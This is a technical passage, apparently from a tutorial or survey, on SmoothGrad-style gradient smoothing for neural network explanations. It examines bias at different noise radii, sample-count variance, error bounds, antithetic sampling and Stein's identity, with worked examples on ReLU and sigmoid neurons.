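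The expansion fails for ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear. Their second and higher derivatives are zero inside each piece and don't exist at the edges, so the expansion predicts no bias at any radius wherever the gradient exists. This prediction is wrong in the earlier ReLU example with five draws, where the smoothed gradient was 0.841 and the point gradient was 1.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most modern networks are only piecewise differentiable. They defend the expansion by citing proofs that networks can approximate smooth functions. However, two functions can have almost the same values but very different higher derivatives. For example, the softplus function, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, is a smooth approximation to the ReLU that differs from it by at most 0.69/β, but its second derivative at zero is β/4. Increasing β therefore improves the approximation but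 sharpens the bend, so the first few terms of the expansion are useful only at smaller radii.

### A ReLU neuron at different radii

For a single ReLU neuron, we can calculate the smoothed gradient without an expansion. The activation is max(0, z), with z = w·x + b as before. Noise changes the sum to z + sv, where v is a single standard normal number and s = σ‖w‖. The gradient at a noisy copy is w if z + sv is positive and zero otherwise. The sum is positive when v is greater than −z/s, which has probability Φ(z/s), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. So

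smoothed gradient = w Φ(z/s)

Suppose ‖w‖ = 1. A neuron with z = −1 is inactive, so its point gradient is zero, while a neuron with z = 1 is active. The table gives Φ(z/s) for both neurons, which is also the length of their smoothed gradients.

| σ | Φ for z = −1 (inactive) | Φ for z = 1 (active) | Average activation for z = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0 | about 1 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.977 | 0.004 |
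| 1 | 0.159 | 0.841 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.691 | 0.396 |

At σ = 0.1, the smoothed gradient is practically the same as the point gradient. As the radius grows, the inactive neuron gains a gradient and the active one loses part of its own. Both approach w/2, so at a very wide radius the smoothed gradient no longer shows whether the neuron was active at x. (At σ = 0.5, only about 23 noisy copies in 1,000 activate the inactive neuron, so a small sample may well miss them all.)

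A neuron's threshold is the set of inputs at which z is zero, and its effect on the smoothed gradient depends on its distance from x. That distance is |z|/‖w‖, and dividing it by σ gives |z|/s. A threshold more than about three radii away has almost no effect. This is true even in the photograph example, where each noisy copy lies about 58 units from the original, because nearly all of that displacement runs parallel to the threshold. With σ = 0.15, a flat threshold only 1 unit away is 6.7 standard deviations off, so the noise practically never crosses it.

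The very large number of thresholds in a deep ReLU network divide the input space into pieces on which the network is linear. The smoothed gradient is the average of the gradients of these pieces, weighted by the share of noisy copies that land in each. The radius determines which pieces the copies land in, and therefore which gradients contribute to the average.

For an active neuron, the formula gives a bias of −wΦ(−z/s). This bias does not appear in the Taylor series in σ because it shrinks faster than any power of σ as the radius approaches zero. Exactly at the threshold, the smoothed gradient is w/2 at every radius.

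### Why SmoothGrad uses so much noise

Smilkov and colleagues justified smoothing with the experiment described earlier, in which a pixel's slopes fluctuated while the image looked the same to a person. They argued that nothing in standard training makes slopes vary smoothly, so a local average should be more meaningful than the gradient at any one point. The evidence is narrow because the published plot follows one pixel of one image along one random direction. They also suggested an alternative explanation, that noise may affect the network's response to some textures more than others.

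The experiment also doesn't explain why Smilkov and colleagues recommend so much noise. It used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which didn't visibly change the image. Judging by eye, they preferred maps made with noise of 10% to 20% of the input range, which is ten to twenty times as wide on a scale from 0 to 1. If the only purpose were to average out fluctuations between images that look identical, a much smaller radius ought to be enough.

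Bykov, Hedström and colleagues observed in *NoiseGrad* that noise of 10% to 20% is large enough to move images across the decision boundary, where the network's predicted class changes, and that it substantially lowers the classifier's accuracy. They hypothesize that SmoothGrad works partly because some noisy copies land near the boundary, where the gradients are largest.

The saturated sigmoid neuron makes this plausible. If we treat its activation as the probability of a class, the boundary lies where the weighted sum is 0. The slope is 0.25 there and only 0.0025 at the starting sum of 6. With s = 3, about 16% of noisy copies have a sum between −3 and 3, but they contribute about 80% of the smoothed gradient. The average therefore mostly describes the boundary rather than the neighbourhood of x. This effect would be weaker for raw class scores, which don't saturate as probabilities do.

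Bykov and colleagues used their hypothesis to design another method, NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of its input. They chose enough noise to cut the accuracy's margin over guessing by about 5%, to bring the boundary close to the image. In a test on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, 73% of the highest-ranked pixels lay on the digit with the plain gradient, compared with 83% with either SmoothGrad or NoiseGrad. These results fit the hypothesis, but averaging over noisy weights also smooths out fluctuations, which could also explain the improvement. A direct test would compare the gradients of noisy copies that come close to the boundary with those of copies that stay far from it.

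### Is smoothing an error or the aim?

Researchers disagree about whether the difference between the smoothed gradient and the point gradient is a fault. As in the first ReLU example, the difference counts as bias only if the goal is to estimate the point gradient. Smilkov and colleagues were trying to estimate the neighbourhood average.

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) treats the difference as a loss of faithfulness, on the grounds that SmoothGrad explains a blurred surrogate instead of the network the researcher asked about. Its "explanation gap" is the squared distance between the gradients of the two networks, summed over the data. The point gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so this measure can't show that a smoothed gradient is the better explanation.

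They can't usually compute the gap itself, so they compare the graininess of the maps. They split each map into coarse and fine spatial patterns and calculate the average frequency, which is higher for grainier maps. The change in this average stands in for the gap. The table gives their averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000:

| Network and dataset | Point gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
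| Convolutional network with ReLUs, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 |
| Convolutional network with softplus units, Imagenette | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 |
| ViT-B16 (a vision transformer), ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 |

SmoothGrad reduced the graininess by 27% for the first network, about 6% for ResNet-50 and less than 1% for the transformer. How much it smooths a map therefore depends heavily on the network. But a small change in average frequency doesn't prove that two maps match, since two equally grainy maps can highlight different pixels.

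Training a network with softplus units is another way to get a smoother map. Mehrpanah and colleagues tried this because a ReLU blurred with Gaussian noise looks much like a softplus function. The point gradients of their softplus networks were less grainy than even the SmoothGrad maps of the ReLU network, with no explanation gap. This helps researchers who are free to choose the network, but not those who have to explain an existing ReLU network, because the softplus network is a different model.

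Zhou and colleagues also caution that the smoothed gradient is not guaranteed to represent the original faithfully. A similar problem arises when engineers fine-tune language models without backpropagation, by perturbing the weights at random and measuring the change in the loss (the training error). Dbouk, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2026), in *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, stress that such methods approximate the gradient of a smoothed loss, not the true loss. This is acceptable in fine-tuning because engineers can check whether the true loss goes down. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that a sensitivity map has no ground truth to check it against.

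However, the smoothed gradient also describes the original neuron. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves that it equals the slopes of the linear approximation that best fits the neuron over the noisy copies, as measured by mean squared error. For the inactive ReLU neuron with z = −1 and σ = 2, the point gradient is zero and predicts that the activation never changes. The linear approximation with the smoothed gradient as its slope accounts for 56% of the variance in activation across the noisy copies.

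The right target therefore depends on what the researcher wants to predict. To predict the effect of a very small change to this input, they need the point gradient, and smoothing adds error. The smoothed gradient at σ = 2 is the best linear summary of the effect of noise with σ = 2. Using the smoothed gradient commits them to a particular σ, so they need a reason, beyond a better-looking map, to care about noise of that size.

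### Wider noise gives steadier explanations

A common complaint about gradient maps is that two nearly identical images can have very different ones. Blurring helps with this, and the same 2021 paper, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, states a guarantee. Suppose that the length of the gradient never exceeds G anywhere. Then for any two inputs x and x′,

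‖∇a_σ(x) − ∇a_σ(x′)‖ ≤ (G/2σ) ‖x − x′‖

The smoothed gradient is Lipschitz with constant G/(2σ), which limits how fast it can change from one input to the next. Doubling the radius halves that limit, and the number of input coordinates doesn't appear in the formula.

The theorem's constant is slightly too small. The proof drops a factor of two when it converts between two measures of the distance between distributions, so it only supports G/σ. A counterexample is a(x) = |x|, the sum of the two ReLU neurons max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its gradient has length 1, so G = 1. Its smoothed gradient is 2Φ(x/σ) − 1, which changes at a rate of about 0.80/σ at x = 0, faster than the 0.5/σ that the theorem allows. The correct constant is √(2/π)G/σ, or about 0.80G/σ. The limit is still proportional to 1/σ.

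The guarantee is weak for images. Two gradients of length at most G can't differ by more than 2G, so the limit is useful only when the inputs are less than about 2.5σ apart. In the photograph example, invisible noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves the image by about 3.9 units, or 26σ when σ is 0.15. The corrected limit for such a pair is about 21G, far above the 2G maximum. In practice, smoothed gradients may still vary much less than this limit allows, but the theorem doesn't prove that they do.

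The theorem also describes the exact smoothed gradient, the one you would get with infinitely many samples. In the paper's experiments on company bankruptcy data, smaller radii needed fewer samples to produce steady explanations. This is consistent with the theorem, because with few samples, part of the difference between two maps is sampling error.

A steadier explanation isn't necessarily more faithful, since a map that was identical for every photograph would pass any test of steadiness. As the radius grows, the estimated sensitivities of the inactive and active ReLU neurons both approach w/2, so their explanations become steadier by depending less on the input.

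In measurements by Bykov and colleagues on the pasted digits, SmoothGrad improved stability much more than faithfulness. It lowered a measure of how much the map changes under small changes to the image from 0.076 to 0.059, an improvement of 23%. Faithfulness, measured by whether the pixels with high scores affect the output, rose only from 0.341 to 0.347. That increase is tiny compared with the standard deviation of the scores of individual images, which was about 0.16.

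### When noisy inputs stop resembling data

Gaussian noise may produce an unsuitable neighbourhood even for a researcher who wants a neighbourhood average. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, but Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, so with enough noise the copies look like nothing in the training data. Training puts little constraint on how the network behaves on these copies, yet their gradients count as much as any others in the average.

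A neuron with two inputs shows how this can mislead. Suppose the inputs are always equal in real data, like two neighbouring pixels in a smooth patch of sky, and the activation is

a(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 5 max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.1)

On real data the second part is always zero, so the gradient is (1, 0). Adding noise makes the inputs differ by a random amount with standard deviation σ√2. At σ = 0.02, the difference almost never exceeds 0.1, and the smoothed gradient is still about (1, 0). At σ = 0.15, it exceeds 0.1 in 32% of the noisy copies, and the smoothed gradient becomes (2.59, −1.59). On the map, raising x₂ would then appear to strongly lower the activation. The smoothed gradient is a correct average over the noisy copies, but it describes behaviour that never occurs on real data, and more samples would only estimate the same average more precisely.

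Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour acknowledge that independent Gaussian noise can't reflect the structure of the data, which is a limitation of their framework. Noise also pushes some colour values outside their valid range, an effect that *AdaptGrad* measured.

Training the network on noisy images makes the noisy copies less unlike its training data. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images made the maps cleaner even without averaging, and that doing both gave the most coherent maps. But this changes the network, as the softplus units do. For a network already trained on clean images, a practical check is its accuracy on the noisy copies at the chosen radius. A large drop means that many of the averaged gradients come from images the network misclassifies. High accuracy is only partly reassuring, because a network can correctly classify an unnatural image even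 when its gradients there differ from those on real data.

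## What the sample count changes

The sample count determines how far a single run's average is likely to be from the quantity it estimates, which depends on the radius. In the five-sample ReLU example, a second run with fresh noise could easily give 0.6 or 1.0 instead of 0.8. Larger samples reduce these differences, but the number of samples needed varies widely with the neuron, the radius and the target quantity.

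### The variance of an averaged gradient

Faint noise changes a smooth neuron's slopes roughly in proportion to the noise:

∇a(x + σu) ≈ ∇a(x) + σHu

H is the Hessian, a d-by-d table of second derivatives. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is the change in slope i per unit of change in coordinate j. Slope i therefore differs from its value at x by σ(Hᵢ₁u₁ + … + Hᵢ_du_d). This is a sum of independent normal numbers, so its variance is σ²(Hᵢ₁² + … + Hᵢ_d²). Adding the variances of all d slopes gives σ²‖H‖², where ‖H‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries (‖H‖ is the Frobenius norm of H). Averaging n independent copies divides the variance by n:

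variance of the average gradient ≈ σ²‖H‖²/n

The standard error is the square root of the variance, σ‖H‖/√n. For a linear neuron, H is zero, so a single noisy copy of the input gives the exact gradient.

The function a(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3x₁x₂ has gradient (5, 3) at the point (1, 1). Its second derivatives are 2, 3, 3 and 0, so ‖H‖² = 22. With σ = 0.1 and n = 50, the variance is 0.01 × 22/50 = 0.0044 and the standard error is 0.066, about 1% of the gradient's length.

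The formula works only while the slopes change in proportion to the noise. The saturated sigmoid neuron, with a weighted sum of 6, shows what happens beyond that range. As before, s is the standard deviation of the noise in the weighted sum:

| s | Smoothed slope | Standard deviation of one slope, by the formula | Actual standard deviation | Copies for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
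| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.0040 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 | 155 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.0074 | 0.054 | 440 |

At s = 3, the formula gives only about a seventh of the true scatter. The average depends largely on the few copies that land on the steep part of the curve, and their number varies from run to run.

The variance grows with the radius, which would explain why smaller radii needed fewer samples in the bankruptcy experiments in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. In the same experiments, a network that reached 86% accuracy after a short training run needed more samples than one that reached 96%, so a sample count that is enough for one network may be too small for another.

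### Why the usual trade-off is missing

Suppose that the target is the point gradient. Adding the squared bias from the Taylor expansion to the variance gives

mean squared error ≈ (σ⁴/4)‖∇Δa(x)‖² + σ²‖H‖²/n

Both terms shrink as σ falls, and at σ = 0 a single backward pass gives the exact answer. In most smoothing problems in statistics, a narrower window reduces the bias but raises the variance because fewer data points fall inside it. Here, every noisy copy gives an exact gradient, however small σ is. A researcher who wants the point gradient of a smooth neuron therefore has no reason to add noise.

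A trade-off appears if the target is an average over a wide neighbourhood. Suppose that the target is the sigmoid neuron's smoothed slope at s = 3, which is 0.026, but the researcher can afford only five samples. Sampling at s = 3 has no bias and a mean squared error of 0.00059. Sampling at s = 1 gives a badly biased answer, around 0.004, but its mean squared error is lower, at 0.00048, because the readings scatter so little. From seven samples on, the correct radius is better. (With five samples, neither estimate is much use, since the typical error is nearly as large as the slope itself.)

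A researcher who has activations but no gradients also faces a trade-off. They must divide small changes in activation by σ, which magnifies any error in the activations when σ is tiny.

For ReLU neurons, the variance does not always vanish as σ shrinks. If each noisy copy activates the neuron with probability p, the variance of the neuron's average gradient is ‖w‖²p(1 − p)/n. For a neuron exactly at its threshold, p is one half for every σ, so the variance stays at ‖w‖²/(4n). In a deep ReLU network, some thresholds may lie very close to x, and the variance they cause disappears only when σ is well below their distance from x.

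### The precision of response measures

Estimates of the mean absolute response and the mean squared response scatter even when the neuron is perfectly linear. If the neuron has gradient g and each input gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the change in activation is σ‖g‖z, where z is a standard normal variable. The mean of |z| is 0.798 and its standard deviation is √(1 − 2/π) = 0.603, so with n samples the relative standard error of the mean absolute response is 0.76/√n. The mean of z² is 1 and its variance is 2, so the relative standard error of the mean squared response is √(2/n).

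| Sample count | Mean absolute response | Mean squared response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 45% |
| 50 | 11% | 20% |
| 100 | 7.6% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 4.5% |

Neither formula contains σ, because doubling σ doubles both the response and its scatter. Neither contains the number of input coordinates, because a linear neuron responds only to the part of the noise that lies along its gradient. A hundred noisy copies are therefore as informative for a photograph with 150,528 values as for a table row with 15 values.

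The mean squared response has about twice the relative standard error of the mean absolute response, mostly because it is measured in squared units. Taking the square root roughly halves the relative error, so the root of the mean squared response has a relative standard error of about 7.1% at n = 100, slightly lower than that of the mean absolute response.

These percentages can be far off for neurons that aren't close to linear. At σ = 1.5, the peak neuron from the earlier comparison loses almost all of its activation on nearly every copy, so 100 samples give its mean absolute response to within about 2%. The saturated neuron doesn't respond at all to most copies and responds strongly to a few, which raises the standard error of its estimate to 18%.

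### Neurons that the noise rarely activates

The worst case is a neuron that reacts to very few copies. The inactive ReLU neuron with z = −1 becomes active on 2.3% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5. The chance that 50 copies all miss the active region is 0.977⁵⁰, or about 32%. In those runs, all 50 readings are zero, so the average gradient and its estimated standard error are both exactly zero. The researcher cannot tell from these results that the samples missed the active region.

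The other runs aren't accurate either. The average can only be a multiple of 1/50, so one active copy gives 0.02, two give 0.04 and three give 0.06, while the true value is 0.023. The relative standard error for such a neuron is √((1 − p)/(np)), which is large when p is small:

| σ | Share of copies that activate the neuron | Relative standard error at n = 50 | Runs with no active copy |
|---|---|---|---|
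| 0.5 | 0.023 | 93% | 32% |
| 1 | 0.159 | 33% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 0.309 | 21% | practically none |

Unlike with the sigmoid neuron, a wider radius lowers the relative error here. The absolute standard error rises from 0.021 at σ = 0.5 to 0.065 at σ = 2, but the smoothed gradient grows by a larger factor.

The smoothed gradients at the two radii are different quantities, so the researcher can't measure sensitivity at σ = 0.5 by sampling at the wider radius, even though that takes fewer copies. Estimating the value at σ = 0.5 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 4,300 copies, while 131 are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the neuron activate at least once. If none of 50 copies activates the neuron, its activation probability could still be as high as about 6%, so "no response in 50 samples" is a more accurate report than "zero sensitivity".

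### Absolute values and lengths are biased upwards

The average gradient is an unbiased estimate of the smoothed gradient for any number of samples. But researchers often rank neurons or colour a map by the average gradient's length or the absolute value of each slope. Random scatter inflates both on average, so neurons can look more sensitive than they are.

Write ḡ for the average gradient, g_σ for the smoothed gradient and V for the total variance of the gradient at a single noisy copy. Then

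E‖ḡ‖² = ‖g_σ‖² + V/n

The extra term V/n is the variance of the average. If ‖g_σ‖² is 1 and V is 50, the expected squared length is 2 with 50 samples, twice the true value, and 1.1 with 500 samples.

The bias matters most when the true value is small. The peak neuron's smoothed gradient is exactly zero. At σ = 0.1, a typical slope is 4.4, so the standard error of the average is 4.4/√50 = 0.62 with 50 samples, and the absolute value of the average is about 0.50 in a typical run. The ReLU neuron just below its threshold has a true smoothed gradient of 0.31. A ranking by absolute value at n = 50 will therefore usually wrongly place the peak neuron above the ReLU neuron. At n = 500, the peak neuron's typical value falls to 0.16.

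The same effect produces a background of false sensitivity in a map of pixel slopes. A pixel with a smoothed slope of zero still appears, with a brightness proportional to its standard error. Going from 50 to 800 samples cuts this background to a quarter, so the map looks cleaner even though the true slopes have not changed.

Two simple corrections remove the bias from the squared length. One is to estimate V from the scatter of the n gradients and subtract V/n. The other is to split the noisy copies into two halves, average the gradients in each half, and take the dot product of the two averages, ḡ_A·ḡ_B. The errors in the two halves are independent, so their product averages to zero. Either corrected estimate can be negative, which means the sample is too small to distinguish the smoothed gradient from zero.

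Taking absolute values before averaging makes the average converge to the expected absolute slope, which is large for the peak neuron, with no upward bias at any sample count. Sarpong and Commey point out that this version of SmoothGrad is not the gradient of any smoothed model, because the average of an absolute value differs from the absolute value of an average. A description such as "absolute SmoothGrad" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the order of the two steps.

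### How many samples guarantee a given error

A standard error describes typical scatter, but a researcher may want a guarantee. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* offers one for SmoothGrad. With G again the maximum length of the gradient, the paper's Proposition 1 states that, for some constant C, a sample count of

n ≥ C(G/ε)² ln(d/δ)

puts the average gradient within a distance ε of the smoothed gradient with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of coordinates d appears only inside a logarithm, so going from 15 inputs to 150,528 would raise the requirement only modestly.

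The published proof doesn't establish this. It works through the coordinates one at a time and claims that, with this sample count, each slope has an error of at most ε/√d, except with probability δ/d. If all d slopes meet that limit, their squared errors add up to at most ε², as required. The problem is the claim about a single slope. Each slope lies between −G and G, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded numbers, gives

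P(error in one slope > t) ≤ 2e^(−nt²/(2G²))

Setting t = ε/√d and requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ/d leads to

n ≥ 2d(G/ε)² ln(2d/δ)

The coordinate-by-coordinate proof asks for more samples than necessary by a factor of d. With ε = 0.1G and δ = 0.05, it requires about 19,000 samples for 15 inputs and 470 million for the photograph.

Fortunately, the proposition itself is true for two or more inputs, because a better argument treats the gradient as a whole. A version of Hoeffding's inequality for vectors gives

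P(‖ḡ − g_σ‖ ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−nε²/(8G²))

so n ≥ 8(G/ε)² ln(2/δ) is enough. For the same ε and δ this is 8 × 100 × 3.69, or about 2,950 samples, and d has dropped out completely. The coordinate-by-coordinate argument is so much worse because it allows every slope to have the largest possible range. If the whole gradient has length at most G, its slopes can't all be close to G at once.

We can improve on 2,950 with a short calculation. The variance of the average is at most G²/n, so the average length of the error is at most G/√n. Replacing one noisy copy with another moves ḡ by at most 2G/n. McDiarmid's inequality limits how far a result can stray from its average when each random draw has only a small effect on it. Here it shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

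‖ḡ − g_σ‖ ≤ (G/√n)(1 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

For ε = 0.1G and δ = 0.05, about 1,190 samples satisfy this.

The experiments in the paper needed far fewer samples. They used small networks with 2, 11 or 15 inputs and compared SmoothGrad with C-LIME, a method that fits a linear function to the network's outputs at the noisy copies. Both methods converge to the smoothed gradient, so the distance between their results reflects their combined sampling error. At σ² = 1, they agreed closely after about 100 samples on all three datasets. In a separate test of whether similar inputs receive similar explanations, SmoothGrad levelled off at about 200 samples.

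A gap of this size is normal because a worst-case guarantee has to cover networks whose gradients vary between extremes, while most networks have a variance far below G². But the guarantee can also be too weak to be useful, because it measures the error relative to the largest gradient anywhere. The sigmoid neuron's largest slope is 0.25, so an error of 0.1G is 0.025, nearly as large as the smoothed slope of 0.026 at s = 3. To guarantee an error within 10% of that slope with 95% probability, the vector bound requires about 277,000 samples. Based on the neuron's actual variance, about 1,700 are enough. The scatter in a pilot run is therefore a better guide to the sample count than G, as long as the pilot is large enough to include the rare copies with steep slopes.

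### How much published maps change with the sample count

*SAM* compared maps made with 50 samples, the usual default, with maps made with 100 to 800. It used 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four networks: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and an adversarially robust version of each, trained to ignore small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. It measured the similarity of the maps by their pixel rankings, edge directions and visual structure.

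The robust networks' similarity scores were all close to the maximum of 1, while the ordinary networks scored lower on all three measures. The ordinary networks' maps often looked stable, but their pixel values differed. The total pixel-by-pixel difference between 50 and 800 samples was more than five times as large for the ordinary ResNet as for the robust one.

The variance formula suggests that this is because a robust network's gradient changes less when the input changes, so the noisy copies give similar gradients and their average settles quickly. *SAM* measured this stability directly by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the photographs. The gradients before and after were about 36 times as similar for the robust networks as for the ordinary ones, measured by the correlation between pixel rankings. But the robust networks were less accurate. The robust ResNet classified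 56% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary one.

Most of the difference between the maps at 50 and 800 samples probably comes from sampling error in the 50-sample map. If every map uses fresh noise, the expected squared difference between maps with n₁ and n₂ samples is V(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where V is the variance of a one-sample map. For 50 and 800 samples this is 0.021V, of which 0.020V comes from the 50-sample map. For two 50-sample maps it is 0.040V, nearly twice as much. So a researcher can measure the instability of a 50-sample map by making a second one with a different random seed, which takes one-sixteenth as many samples as an 800-sample map.

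*SAM* concludes that it is hard to tune the sample count, n, to obtain an accurate explanation, because maps from different classifiers vary by different amounts. This is a fair warning against using one default for every network. But raising n always brings the sample average closer, in expectation, to the smoothed gradient, and the only drawback is more computation. So n has no intermediate best value, unlike the radius, which can be too large.

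In a second experiment in *SAM*, as the sample count rose from 0 (the plain gradient) to 800, the ordinary ResNet's SmoothGrad map grew more similar to the robust ResNet's plain gradient map, by a factor of up to about 1.4 on average. *SAM* warns that users could mistake one network's behaviour for the other's. However, some increase is bound to happen if the two maps have anything in common, because averaging more samples reduces the random speckle that hides the resemblance. Suppose the speckle at n = 50 has the same variance across pixels as the true pattern. The map's correlation with a perfect copy of the pattern would be only 0.71, and it would rise to 0.97 at n = 800 although the pattern stayed the same. The step from 0 to 50 samples also replaces the point gradient with the smoothed gradient, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this change from the effect of averaging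 out speckle.

### Getting more precision from the same number of runs

Extra independent samples reduce the standard error slowly, so it helps to choose draws whose errors cancel. The simplest method is to use antithetic pairs, which match every noise vector u with −u. The gradients at the two perturbed inputs are approximately ∇a(x) + σHu and ∇a(x) − σHu, so averaging them cancels the terms containing H. For a quadratic neuron, the gradient is linear in the input, so one pair gives the exact smoothed gradient. For other smooth neurons, the remaining variance shrinks like σ⁴ instead of σ², which makes it much smaller when σ is small.

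Pairing helps less at large radii. For the sigmoid neuron at s = 3, it reduces the variance by only about 23% for the same number of gradients. It also hardly helps the inactive ReLU neuron at σ = 0.5, because usually neither u nor −u activates it. But for a ReLU neuron exactly at its threshold, exactly one member of every pair activates it, so a single pair gives the exact answer, w/2.

Antithetic pairs help when estimating signed slopes, but they waste samples when estimating the mean absolute response of a nearly linear neuron. The activation rises by some amount at x + σu and falls by the same amount at x − σu, so both copies give the same absolute change. A hundred copies in 50 pairs then give only 50 different readings, and the relative standard error is 11% instead of the 7.6% from 100 independent copies. Pairs also waste samples when estimating the mean squared response.

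Another method is to share the noise between the neurons under comparison. This costs nothing extra, because one forward pass on a noisy copy computes the activation of every neuron in the network. If a noise vector happens to point in a direction that affects both neurons strongly, both responses are too high, and much of the error cancels in their difference. For two linear neurons with gradients of equal length, the benefit depends on the angle between the gradients:

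| Correlation between the two changes in activation | Reduction in the variance of the difference |
|---|---|
| 0 (perpendicular gradients) | 0% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 78% |
| 1 (parallel gradients) | 100% |

The figures are for the mean absolute response. Reducing the variance by 78% improves precision as much as taking 4.5 times as many samples. To show this improvement, the researcher has to calculate the standard error from the difference between the two neurons' absolute responses on each noisy copy. Combining the neurons' separate standard errors as if they were independent would give a standard error that is too large.

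A common test of an explanation method compares its maps for an input x and a slightly altered x′. If the noise is drawn separately for each input, sampling error will make the maps differ even when x and x′ are identical. Here too, adding the same noise vectors to both inputs removes most of the difference caused by sampling error.

### Many inputs instead of many perturbations

Often the researcher wants to know how a neuron behaves across a whole dataset, not at one input. They then have to divide a fixed number of runs between inputs and perturbations. Suppose they use m inputs with k noisy copies of each. Let B be the variance of the exact response from one input to another, and W the average variance of the readings for a single input. The variance of the overall average is

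B/m + W/(mk)

Using more copies per input reduces only the second term, while using more inputs reduces both. For a fixed total mk, it is therefore best to use as many inputs as possible, with one noisy copy of each.

The difference can be large. For a nearly linear neuron, the relative variance W of a single absolute change is 0.76² = 0.57. Suppose that the neuron's exact response varies between inputs with a relative standard deviation of 50%, so that B = 0.25. With 10,000 noisy copies in total:

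| Inputs | Copies of each | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.9% |

This comparison doesn't count the clean run that the researcher needs for each input to calculate a change in activation. When those runs are counted, the most efficient number of copies per input is √(W/B), about 1.5 in the example, so one or two copies are still best. More copies are worthwhile when new inputs are scarce, or when the neuron responds about equally to every input and B is small.

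*Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (Araya, Datres and Kutyniok, 2025) estimates how often random flips in the input change the output of spiking networks, whose neurons send out pulses like those in a brain. The estimate involves three sample counts: 10 random sets of weights, 100 data points and 100 perturbations, for up to 100,000 combinations. Any error due to variation between networks shrinks only with more sets of weights, however many data points and perturbations are used. For random networks, drawing new weights takes almost no computation, so drawing them more often would give a more precise average for about the same computation. For trained networks, each new set of weights takes another training run, so a researcher may have enough computing power for only a few.

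Using more inputs and fewer perturbations of each doesn't help when explaining a single photograph. The estimate is for that one input x, so only increasing the number of noisy copies of x reduces the error.

### Smoothed gradients without sampling

Sampling error shrinks only as 1/√n, so researchers have looked for more direct ways to compute the smoothed gradient. For a single ReLU neuron, the earlier formula w Φ(z/s) does this. A deep network's gradient is the product of its layers' Jacobians, which are tables of each layer's slopes. In a ReLU network, the weights in this product are fixed, and noise only changes which neurons are active.

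Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) introduce a method called SmoothDiff in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*. It breaks the network's expected Jacobian into parts and deals only with the nonlinear steps, which cause the erratic gradients. They report that it is more than 100 times as fast as SmoothGrad. If the speedup holds for other networks, it would remove the main reason for stopping at a few dozen samples.

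Such methods must account for dependence between layers. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the factors are uncorrelated, and neurons in successive layers tend to switch on together. An extreme example is a ReLU applied twice, max(0, max(0, x)), at x = 0. Both steps are active for the same half of the noisy copies, so the smoothed slope is 0.5. A method that ignored the dependence would multiply the two separate probabilities and get 0.25. This result would have no sampling error but a bias of 50%, which more computation would not reduce. A researcher can check for this bias on a few inputs by comparing the fast result with a SmoothGrad average over several thousand samples.

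*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) also avoids repeated random runs. Its method, Semantic Pullbacks, replaces the abrupt on-off switching in the backward pass with gradual switching computed directly from a formula. Its aim is similar to SmoothGrad's, but it doesn't estimate the smoothed gradient for a chosen σ. The paper also combines the two methods by averaging Semantic Pullbacks maps over noisy inputs.

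## Estimating gradients from activations alone

SmoothGrad needs backpropagation, which isn't always an option. A company that sells access to a closed model may return only the model's outputs. Some networks contain steps with no useful slope, such as the all-or-nothing pulses of a spiking network. Backpropagation also takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to store each layer's activations until the backward pass reaches that layer. To save this memory, Dbouk and colleagues study fine-tuning that uses only forward passes.

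Even with full access to a model, backpropagation is a slow way to get the gradients of many neurons. One forward pass computes every activation in the network, but each neuron's gradient needs its own backward pass. For 10,000 neurons and an input of 4,096 numbers, backpropagation takes 10,000 backward passes, or 500,000 if SmoothGrad averages each gradient over 50 noisy copies of the input. Estimating the gradients by changing one input coordinate at a time takes 4,097 forward passes, one on the clean input and one for each coordinate, because each pass computes the activations of all 10,000 neurons.

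Activation-only estimators are methods that use only forward passes. They can estimate both the smoothed gradient and the point gradient because of Stein's identity, a result about normally distributed random numbers.

### Stein's identity

Start with a neuron that has a single input, and write φ(u) for the standard normal density, e^(−u²/2)/√(2π). Its derivative is φ′(u) = −uφ(u). Multiply the activation at each noisy copy by the noise that produced it, take the average, and integrate by parts:

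E[a(x + σu)u] = ∫ a(x + σu) uφ(u) du = −∫ a(x + σu) φ′(u) du = σ ∫ a′(x + σu) φ(u) du

The boundary terms vanish because φ falls towards zero much faster than the activation can grow. The last integral is the average slope over the noisy copies. The same steps work for each coordinate of a longer input, so

smoothed gradient = E[a(x + σu)u]/σ

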